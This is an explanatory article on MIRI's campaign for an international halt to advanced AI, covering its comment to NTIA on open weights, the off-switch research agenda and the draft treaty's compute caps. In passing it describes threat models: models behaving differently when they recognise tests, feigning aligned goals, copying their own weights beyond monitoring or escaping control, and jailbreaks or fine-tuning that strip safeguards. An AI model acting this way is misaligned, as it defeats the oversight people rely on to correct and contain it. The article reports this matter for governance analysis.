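# MIRI's plan for an international halt to AI development, and what it means for open model weights

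## MIRI, open weights and the turn to governance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For most of its history it did technical research on how to make such systems safe. Since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wants an internationally coordinated halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and in 2025 it published a research agenda, a book and a draft treaty to support one. A halt works only if governments know who could build a dangerous system and can stop them. Many AI developers publish their finished models for anyone to download, copy and modify, which MIRI believes is one of the things that could defeat a halt.

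Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute. He is a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college, and TIME counted him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers want. The founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, nearly the opposite of the institute's present aim, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after examining it, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it began its best-known research, on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners, including how they should assign probabilities to mathematical statements they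 have not yet proved. A more engineering-heavy programme followed in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this programme had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Their pessimism about alignment comes from a view of how training works. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, compared it with evolution. Natural selection optimised human genomes for passing on genes, but it produced a brain that wants ice cream and video games and invents birth control. Developers who train a powerful system towards one goal might likewise end up with a system that pursues another. Yudkowsky, in *Full Transcript* (2023), an interview on the podcast Bankless, added that scientific fields normally learn from their failures. He thought people could solve alignment with fifty years and unlimited retries, but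 that the first serious failure with a superhuman system would kill everyone. MIRI's researchers did not expect to have fifty years. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of human-level general AI was nine years away and their mean 14.6. The comparison with evolution is only an analogy, and critics object that today's models learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it.

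### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly so that the model predicts the next word a little better. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which is further training to make the model, for instance, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, uses a much smaller set of examples. Running the model to get an answer is called inference and does not change the weights.

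Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every token the model processes. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. A thousand-token answer from it needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, 45 billion times less. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and has to pay only for the computation to run it.

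This is why the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) could call weights "the core component of AI systems" when it asked the public for advice on them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, which is one reason to distinguish "open-weight" from "open source". *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the think tank CNAS, also distinguishes open weights from open-source software, but credits them with some of the same benefits.

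Most people instead use AI by sending requests to a company's servers, through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel for requests from other programs), so the weights never leave the company's machines. In its own reply to the agency, *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI explained that a company running the model itself can monitor requests, answers and any fine-tuning by customers, and can leave much of that work to other AI systems to protect users' privacy. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer avoids this monitoring, and can also remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, at very little cost. MIRI acknowledged that models on a company's servers can be misused too, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and attackers may find it easier to discover these than the company does to block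 them.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. It can patch or switch off a faulty model that runs only on its own servers, but after a release it can delete only its own copy, and everyone else's copies keep working. A leak has the same effect. MIRI cited the leaks of Meta's LLaMA-1 and of a model from the French company Mistral, which someone linked to on the message board 4chan. Researchers have explored two partial remedies. One is a model that runs only on particular chips, so that stolen weights are useless elsewhere. The other is a "self-destructing" model, trained to resist fine-tuning for specified harmful tasks. The developer has to build in either one beforehand. MIRI wrote that without such precautions there is probably no way to regain control.

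### MIRI and openness before 2024

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised openness. Its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Soares welcomed the new organization warmly in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015). He reported conversations with two of the founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, looked forward to working together, and raised no objection to the promise of openness. Six years later he added a correction, which also did not address openness. He wrote that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" at the time, but had written only from the optimism. He had also expected OpenAI to work mainly on making AI more capable, and had hoped it would do some alignment research as well.

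The early public argument against the promise came from outside MIRI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a nuclear device that any household could build and that would destroy half the planet if the builder made a mistake. To prevent any one country from monopolising atomic weapons, the elites in his story send instructions to every home, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Wide distribution helps prevent monopoly but makes accidents more likely. Yudkowsky later made the same argument. The quotation site Quotewise has him calling OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", because the problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing", never that secret elites might get AI. He told Bankless that his alarm dated from 2015. However, these are recollections from after ChatGPT appeared, and MIRI's 2015 announcement contains no such criticism.

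MIRI became more guarded about its own work. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain for safety. His main argument was that the effects of an insight are hard to predict, which he illustrated with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research produced insights like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot classify photographs by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. An alignment insight of that kind might speed up the people building dangerous systems. Soares favoured long delays before publication because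 it could take years to find out which kind of insight MIRI had.

The same worry hampered the research itself. Staff shied away from ideas that might help build more capable AI, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared by default. Writing for outsiders also took time. He expected "substantial" costs too, among them weaker hiring, less outside criticism and harder fundraising. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. The policy dealt with ideas, and MIRI had no frontier model weights to publish. But its logic carries over to weights fairly directly, because publication can't be undone, while someone who holds a result back can still share it later or only with groups they trust.

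On Bankless in February 2023, Yudkowsky applied the same thought to finished systems. He said a large part of the problem is that even if one team builds an AI with limits on it, "somebody else steals it, copies it, runs it themselves" and removes the limits. He advised anyone who found an alternative to present-day neural networks not to tell the world. Asked why countries could not agree to be careful, he wondered how the United States and China would ever come to sign a treaty against large computing clusters, and left the question open.

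A month later he called for roughly that. More than a thousand people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky (2023) responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, arguing that the letter asked for too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first notion of AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. His argument focused on training and the computing clusters used for it. Weights that developers had already published were secondary, and became a pressing concern only when MIRI began to work out how a moratorium would hold.

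### The turn of 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless people. Communications would support that objective. Alignment research would continue as a lower priority, with less hope that it would succeed in time.

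MIRI had changed its mind for two reasons. Its leaders had lost still more confidence in a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected. The public had also listened to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's article was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, hundreds of scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking those present, including Bourgon, for their probability of doomsday. MIRI still thought its policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

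Bourgon's announcement also included a fallback. If governments were not ready for a moratorium, MIRI would push for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means for them to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. One staff member attached a dissent, arguing that MIRI's advantage over the medium and long term still lay in research, which should move towards safety standards and other work that regulators could use. The dissenter expected more from influencing laboratories and scientific advisers than from early regulatory success.

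In May 2024 MIRI's communications team published its own strategy. The team aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and warned that ordinary legislative bargaining would reduce any law to a compromise too weak to matter.

The Technical Governance Team, which MIRI set up the same year, partly met the dissenter's request. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four areas of work: international coordination, security at AI developers, regulation, and "development safeguards", which are meant to ensure that the world could shut down dangerous AI development if there were broad agreement to do so. Much of the team's early output was comments to US agencies. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that its guidance on generative AI should include risks from misaligned systems. It told the US AI Safety Institute that a draft on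 misuse should put more stress on the uncertainty of AI capability tests and sound less optimistic. It also responded to a Bureau of Industry and Security proposal that would have required companies to report on advanced models and computing clusters.

### The comment on open weights

MIRI gave its views on weights in its reply to NTIA, sent on 27 March 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the agency to review models with widely available weights, and the agency received more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024). MIRI had announced two months earlier that it would seek a worldwide halt, but its reply asked for something much narrower. It said that existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that it wanted to set a precedent for later models that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that the release will not cause significant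 harm.

Access to weights lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer. MIRI called this an important consideration in favour of opening up current models further in the short run. For more capable models, it preferred that government fund limited access that would let researchers examine a model's internals without receiving a copy.

To justify confidence that a model is safe from misuse, MIRI proposed that testers, some of them from outside the company, use every available technique to get its help with dangerous tasks such as developing a biological weapon. If they fail, the developer may consider the model safe in that respect. Harm that a system might cause on its own initiative is harder to test for, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had just shown an early sign of such recognition. Releasing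 the weights also weakens any assurance from testing, because people who hold them can fine-tune the model, for a fraction of the original training cost, to acquire abilities it lacked when it was tested.

MIRI accepted releases only where there was confidence that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, but the same document said that nobody has a reliable way to rule those out, even after training. Applied strictly, the condition would forbid nearly every release. MIRI could still favour opening the models of 2024 because it judged them weak across the board, which needs no precise test. That judgement becomes harder as models improve, and the comment names no level of capability or computing at which releases should end. It does say that releasing the weights of sufficiently powerful models would not be appropriate under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,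 because those safety frameworks rely on security measures and safety training that a release would undo.

NTIA had also asked about measuring models by the computing used to train them. The executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which MIRI thought adequate for deciding which developers should share safety information with the government. But MIRI expected the threshold to become outdated, because it estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below the threshold. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly and had to set it using forecasts, though it warned that even this could fail if there were a sudden breakthrough.

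MIRI also tried to estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 dated from March 2022, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model of similar ability, from December 2023. From this 21-month gap, MIRI inferred a lag of about two years and guessed that open equivalents of the leading closed models would exist by early 2026. A single pair of models is weak evidence, and MIRI called the inference naive. But it shows that MIRI already expected restraint by the leading companies to help only for a limited time, because more and more other developers would become able to train comparable models and might publish them.

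### Work and funding since 2025

MIRI now has two main teams, communications and governance, and still does a small amount of alignment research. At the end of 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and had spent most of its time that year promoting their book. The governance team had moved from asking whether an international halt was possible to drafting its terms. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board about verifying AI agreements.

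MIRI is small compared with the industry it wants to stop. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. In December 2025 it was running its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would contribute up to $1.6 million of that by matching other donations. Without new money, MIRI expected to enter 2026 with $10 million in reserve and a projected budget of $8 million for the year. It planned to produce less new material in 2026 and help others spread the existing arguments, while its governance team worked out legislation that politicians could introduce, starting with the monitoring of AI chips.

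## The argument for an off switch and against wide release

MIRI's governance team made its fullest case for a halt in May 2025, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, argued that three of them carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and listed about 400 research questions. They wrote for the team, not for MIRI as a whole.

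Barnett and Scher expect AI systems to surpass human experts in most fields, possibly within the 2020s, and they expect competition to push companies into letting these systems pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Researchers cannot yet inspect which goals a system has picked up in training, and Barnett and Scher think it may take decades to learn how to set those goals reliably. They do not argue for these views at length and refer readers to earlier papers. If they are right, nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goals would be equally deadly whether an American or a Chinese laboratory built it.

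MIRI judges every policy against four dangers. AI could take control away from humanity, which MIRI thinks would probably end in extinction. People could misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Great powers could go to war over AI. Finally, an authoritarian regime or some other harmful arrangement could become permanent, which MIRI calls lock-in.

Barnett and Scher call the spread of powerful AI to many people "proliferation" and think it worsens these dangers in two ways. Terrorists or rogue states could use a model to do harm directly. A model that is useless for weapons could still help more groups do AI research at the frontier, and an agreement to pause would have to bind all of them. Wide release could therefore undermine a halt even if nobody who downloaded the model meant any harm.

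### Building the ability to stop

Barnett and Scher admit that there is too little political will for a halt today. They mainly ask governments to preserve the option by building the off switch first. They think this should be uncontroversial, since building the switch does not commit anyone to using it and the same monitoring would help against terrorism. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction would still have reasons to support it. The switch could also have several levels that stop different activities for different lengths of time.

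MIRI imagines a halt in up to three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow. If American companies had a large enough lead, the United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, but with a small lead it would need China to stop too. A moratorium would come after the pause and last years, decades or longer. Narrow systems, such as those for medicine, would remain legal, and governments might run a single cautious project together. The moratorium would end once there was "justified confidence" that development would not cause a catastrophe.

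They cite two imperfect precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Past bans mostly covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI may be extremely useful to companies and armies until the point where development has to stop. AI is also harder to monitor, because the equipment for dangerous work has many harmless uses.

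The plan relies mainly on controlling chips. Barnett and Scher give four reasons: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies can make them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of MIRI's book, says that an NVIDIA H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and needed the power and cooling of a data centre. It also says that such chips typically do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer's processor, and that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to replicate their supply chain.

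Barnett and Scher do not expect this control to last by itself. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs, developers could spread training over many sites, and more countries could learn to make the chips. They also list open-source models and the theft of weights as possible threats to governing AI through chips.

### The four scenarios

The agenda rates each scenario on the four dangers.

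| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and they come without probabilities. Barnett and Scher seem to assume that each scenario has already come about, so the low ratings for a halt leave out the chance that governments never agree on one or that it collapses. The risks in the columns also differ in severity, since people could recover from many wars and acts of terrorism but not from extinction. Someone who cares most about extinction would rank Threat of Sabotage second and Light-Touch well behind it, even though the agenda rejects both.

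In the US National Project, the American government takes growing control of domestic AI companies and races to superintelligence. It uses AI systems to automate AI research and speed up progress, then turns the result into an advantage large enough to stop every other country's projects. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for this to fail. China could overtake the United States, terrorists could obtain dangerous models, rivals could go to war to stop the project, or progress could run into limits of hardware or software. The AI could turn out to be misaligned. Superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, or the government might abuse its power or be unable to use it. The project has to avoid all seven while moving fast, which leaves little time to notice that a system is only pretending to share its makers' goals.

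Such a project would have to guard its weights closely. Barnett and Scher warn that American companies secure their algorithmic secrets poorly, and perhaps their weights too, and that open models and published training techniques "will clearly lead to proliferation and help other nations catch up". They ask how likely Chinese developers are to get American weights by release, purchase or hacking, and when the government should restrict open release. They rate the scenario's misuse risk as low and count limited proliferation among its advantages. They still find the scenario unacceptable, so keeping weights secret is not enough for them. They argue for a halt mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI, which they rate as high for a closely guarded government project as for today's companies.

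Light-Touch means that governments leave most decisions to the companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, governments were doing this when the agenda appeared and still were in April 2026. Under this approach, Barnett and Scher expect adversaries to steal model weights, because companies will develop advanced systems before they can protect the weights from foreign governments. They think developers will probably also release highly capable models openly, which would "drastically increase" the risk from malicious people, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons.

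One response is to let the models spread while building better defences, which Vitalik Buterin called defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can work because the defences would have to succeed against every dangerous technology. Some attacks, above all biological ones, seem much easier to carry out than to stop, and threats of retaliation would not deter a suicide attacker. But they accept that defences could reduce some of the danger. For example, monitoring companies that synthesise DNA could lower the biological risk at small cost.

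Others value Light-Touch because many competing developers might spread power more evenly than one government project would. Barnett and Scher find the overall effect unclear, since AI could still produce extreme inequality and an ambitious group could still use extortion to seize power. They are more interested in keeping some benefits of wide access, and ask whether developers could train models that are safe to release because nobody can adapt them to dangerous tasks, and whether access through company servers, with light monitoring for misuse, would give people most of what they want. But neither measure would address MIRI's most important objection to Light-Touch, which is that it does nothing about loss of control.

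In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China keep each other's AI weak by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. Supporters call a version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and act before the other gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely or stable this would be. They worry about escalation, and about countries that give up the military race but still build dangerous systems for profit.

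Security here has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model's weights, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. Rivals can see a large training run fairly easily, but they might get no warning if a country needed only a little further training of an existing model to reach a dangerous capability. Countries might then have to delete their strongest models and return to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify. If the weights were already public, deleting the official copies would achieve very little. The agenda suggests that countries could agree on joint measures against proliferation, including restrictions on open source.

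Off Switch and Halt is the only scenario that Barnett and Scher accept. It rates worst on lock-in, because whoever controls the world's AI chips could abuse that control. They argue that a treaty with the same rules for everyone, enforced by many countries, carries less of this risk than one country imposing a halt after winning a race. They do not claim to have a complete strategy, because a halt does not settle how humanity would eventually develop advanced AI.

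A halt also needs protection against the spread of weights. Stolen weights would "complicate global coordination", and AI projects in 2025 were far from able to withstand a foreign government's best efforts to steal them. Tight security, however, makes it harder for other countries to see what a project is doing. On open release, the agenda raises but does not answer the question of what level of proliferation would make an off switch infeasible.

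### What an off switch requires

Two months later, the team's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed the technical means governments would need, beginning with the ability to restrict training, post-training and inference. Which of these matters most depends on how far AI has advanced. If developers have already trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late for that model, and governments have to concentrate on who runs it.

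The paper lists 35 measures in six areas and grades the technology for each as high, medium or low. High means no technical obstacle remains, medium means the measure would take significant effort to put into practice, and low means not even a working prototype exists. The table shows how many measures received each grade.

| Area | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
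| Making chips | Watching for new factories, restricting equipment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring computing | Limits on training computation, controls on consumer chips | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring developers | Outside tests of models, protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting proliferation | Security for weights, limits on open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overseeing research | Tracking key researchers, banning some work on algorithms | 2 | 2 | 0 |

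Fifteen of the measures are technically ready and eight lack a prototype. The grades cover only technology, so espionage and tracking researchers both get a high grade whether or not the public would accept them. On its web page for *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), the team called these ideas "relatively nascent" and hoped that others would develop them.

Six of the measures deal with proliferation. Barnett and colleagues give a medium grade to the two that protect weights and algorithmic secrets from theft. They give a high grade to two others: limiting the open release of models with high-risk capabilities, and "structured access", in which the developer keeps the weights and lets a limited group of users work with the model under controls, for instance through the developer's servers.

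The last two, tying models to particular hardware and making models resist fine-tuning, are the precautions MIRI described to NTIA in 2024, and both get a low grade. MIRI also told the agency that resistance to fine-tuning could plausibly make a model safe to release if the model lacked dangerous capabilities to begin with, but not if it already had them. The measures available now therefore all involve withholding weights, and the ones that might let developers publish a powerful model safely have yet to be invented or made to work.

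The paper then compares five plans for slowing or stopping AI, two of which come from the team. The first, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that leaders act only after AI has done serious damage. Governments would respond to the emergency and then monitor chips worldwide, ban some research on algorithms and limit the release of the most capable models. Barnett and colleagues hope that personal computers would be exempt from monitoring, unless advanced models have already proliferated or dangerous work needs very little computing. Releases today could therefore lead to much more intrusive monitoring later.

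The team's other plan is to stop producing new AI chips. Only dozens of advanced factories matter for this, and rival countries could easily check that no new chips were coming out of them. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control over existing chips or research. A ban on new chips achieves less when more chips already exist, so the plan depends on acting early. The team expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

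Barnett and colleagues conclude that restricting access to models, through security and limits on open release, is essential "for most plans". A plan that stops chip production early enough could be an exception, because it would depend less on what happens to existing models.

They also discuss what governments could do if a dangerous AI system escaped. Shutting it down would be fairly simple if it ran only in data centres. If it had spread across personal computers, they suggest researching options such as switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, but they are unsure whether even these would work. A published model could end up on just as many machines as the self-spreading system they have in mind.

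Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling a few important inputs early would spare people more intrusion later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed their list of measures without endorsing a halt. In issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that society currently has no way to stop the creation of superintelligence if it wanted to, and that it should have one. In the same issue, he reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2, then the strongest open-weight model, which he placed a few months behind the American frontier. If that gap is typical, governments would have only months between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its public release.

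### Why a release could defeat the off switch

An argument against releasing dangerous models can be reconstructed from the texts in four steps, though MIRI does not lay them out in order.

1. *A halt needs a small number of points that governments can control.* The texts come close to stating this. Barnett and Scher favour control of chips partly because so few companies make them, and they write that a pause becomes harder as more groups become able to do frontier work. That a halt strictly *needs* a few such points is an inference. They also ask what else could work, such as steering key researchers into safer jobs.
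2. *Published weights offer no such point.* The texts state this more cautiously. Barnett and colleagues write that proliferation "could make control of models impossible". The unqualified version is an inference, and it is too strong. Somebody who downloads a very large model still needs enough chips to run it, and governments might be able to monitor those chips.
3. *Nobody can undo a release.* MIRI stated this outright to NTIA, calling the release of weights "an irreversible action".
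4. *Governments must therefore stop dangerous models before developers train or release them.* Barnett and colleagues recommend limiting the release of models with high-risk capabilities, and write that authorities could prevent proliferation by preventing the training of such models. They warn that regulating dangerous AI after its deployment "may not be possible at all". That governments *must* act earlier is an inference from these remarks.

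The conclusion follows only if defences are also too weak to contain the harm. If governments and companies could block any harmful use of a released model, a permanent release could still be acceptable. Barnett and Scher list the weakness of defences among their main disagreements with others, and give it as a reason for being much less optimistic about any plan that lets powerful models spread widely.

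MIRI's comment to NTIA gives another reason defence would be hard. Future systems might try to copy their own weights to a place where nobody monitors them. A large company may eventually learn to prevent that, but after an open release everyone running the model would have to prevent it too, including small developers with little security. MIRI said the models of 2024 probably could not do this.

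The argument also leaves open whether governments should step in at training or only at release. As MIRI told NTIA, no test can reliably recognise a dangerous model, and fine-tuning after release could undo a test's result. Governments therefore can't rely on letting companies train what they like and checking each model before it is published. A trained model could also be stolen before release, which is another reason to act at the training stage. These points favour controlling training, with limits on release as a backup.

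The same reasoning weakens the claim that an off switch should be uncontroversial. If a release can destroy the ability to halt, governments have to restrict some releases just to keep the option open, long before anyone decides to use it. Some people would lose access to those models now for the sake of a halt that may never happen. MIRI thinks such restrictions are worthwhile anyway. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which answered a US government request for information in 2025, included restrictions on dangerous proliferation among the measures it recommended regardless of one's view of the extinction risk.

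What is lost by restricting release depends on which models the restriction covers. Barnett and Scher suggest three tests for a model that should not spread: whether it makes AI research five times more productive; whether it reaches "Critical", a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; and whether the world could still build an off switch if the model were public. The last test fits their argument best because it directly addresses the harm they want to prevent. But it is also the hardest to apply, since the answer depends on how many chips governments can find and how little computing the model needs, as well as on the model itself. The agenda does not choose between the tests. The team later had to set specific limits when it drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents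 that treaty, which is designed to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications.

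## What the book and the draft treaty would prohibit

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with today's understanding of AI. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty starts from this claim, argue that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. They add that a system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing those goals. In *Book Review*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong agreed with the thesis but wanted to add "probably" before "dies".

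In the book's policy chapters, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to gather the world's powerful AI chips in places where inspectors can monitor their use. They suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without this monitoring. They would make it illegal to publish research on more capable or more efficient AI methods. The rules would bind every country, and the countries enforcing them would use force against a dangerous project if nothing else worked.

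*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a reply on the book's website, defends the chip limit by arguing that if it is too low, a few people lose the chance to do interesting projects, while if it is too high, everyone dies. It adds that nine H100 chips would cost at least $270,000 anyway. This comparison settles the question for anyone who shares that view of the danger, but someone who puts the risk much lower would care more about how much useful work the limit would prevent.

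MIRI also wants to restrict research, because people could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent methods that need too little computing power for inspectors to notice. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* predicts that a ban on publication would slow this work but not end it, because most scientists obey the law and the rest would have to work without funding or reputable colleagues. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as the United States did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. MIRI acknowledges on the same page that, since nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

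The treaty that MIRI then drafted is milder, and it exists in two versions. Yudkowsky and Soares put the first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warning that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Scher and colleagues published the second in November 2025. Scher had presented the proposal before the book came out, in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and said then that its content might change. Both versions have fifteen articles and the same numerical limits on training, and both borrow heavily from arms-control agreements, above all the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

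*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ FLOP threshold two years before MIRI's drafts. It would have banned developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more compute than that, and regulated those above 10²¹ FLOP. It did not restrict research, and it left the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations. Miotti expected better algorithms to make smaller training runs dangerous, so he wanted countries to review the cap every year. Improved algorithms also make the same cap looser in MIRI's drafts than it was in 2023. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 achieved about as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023.

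### What developers could still train

Both of MIRI's drafts define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could check a half-finished model against that definition. The drafts therefore create a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would also cover a company that broke the limits to make a better translation program.

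The limits divide training runs into three bands.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand; treaty officials approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless treaty officials grant an exemption |

A lower cap of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. Developers would count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the number format they actually use, whichever gives the higher total, so they could not get under a limit by switching to less precise arithmetic.

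For a training run in the middle band, the developer submits its training code and an estimate of how much computation the run will use, and lets officials examine the training data under supervision. Officials may ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Exemptions could cover self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, among other things.

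Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit the computing used in training instead, because officials can define and measure it fairly easily. Their cap is lower than the amount used to train some models that companies have already released. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵, according to MIRI, the first of them GPT-4.

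The cap is so low for two reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before any treaty takes effect. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations by then would be more capable than one trained with the same number today, perhaps much more, and the low cap leaves some room for this.

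Governments have agreed to cut their existing arsenals before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. Scher and colleagues use such precedents to argue that states can carry out a plan of this kind, but acknowledge that the precedents do not prove it would work for AI. One difficulty is that, unlike a limit on tonnage, the cap allows developers to achieve more as methods improve.

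### Finding and watching the chips

Officials can enforce a cap on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft treaty covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s if the chips are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are used together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. But MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab might have, so the rule would affect academic research as well as large companies.

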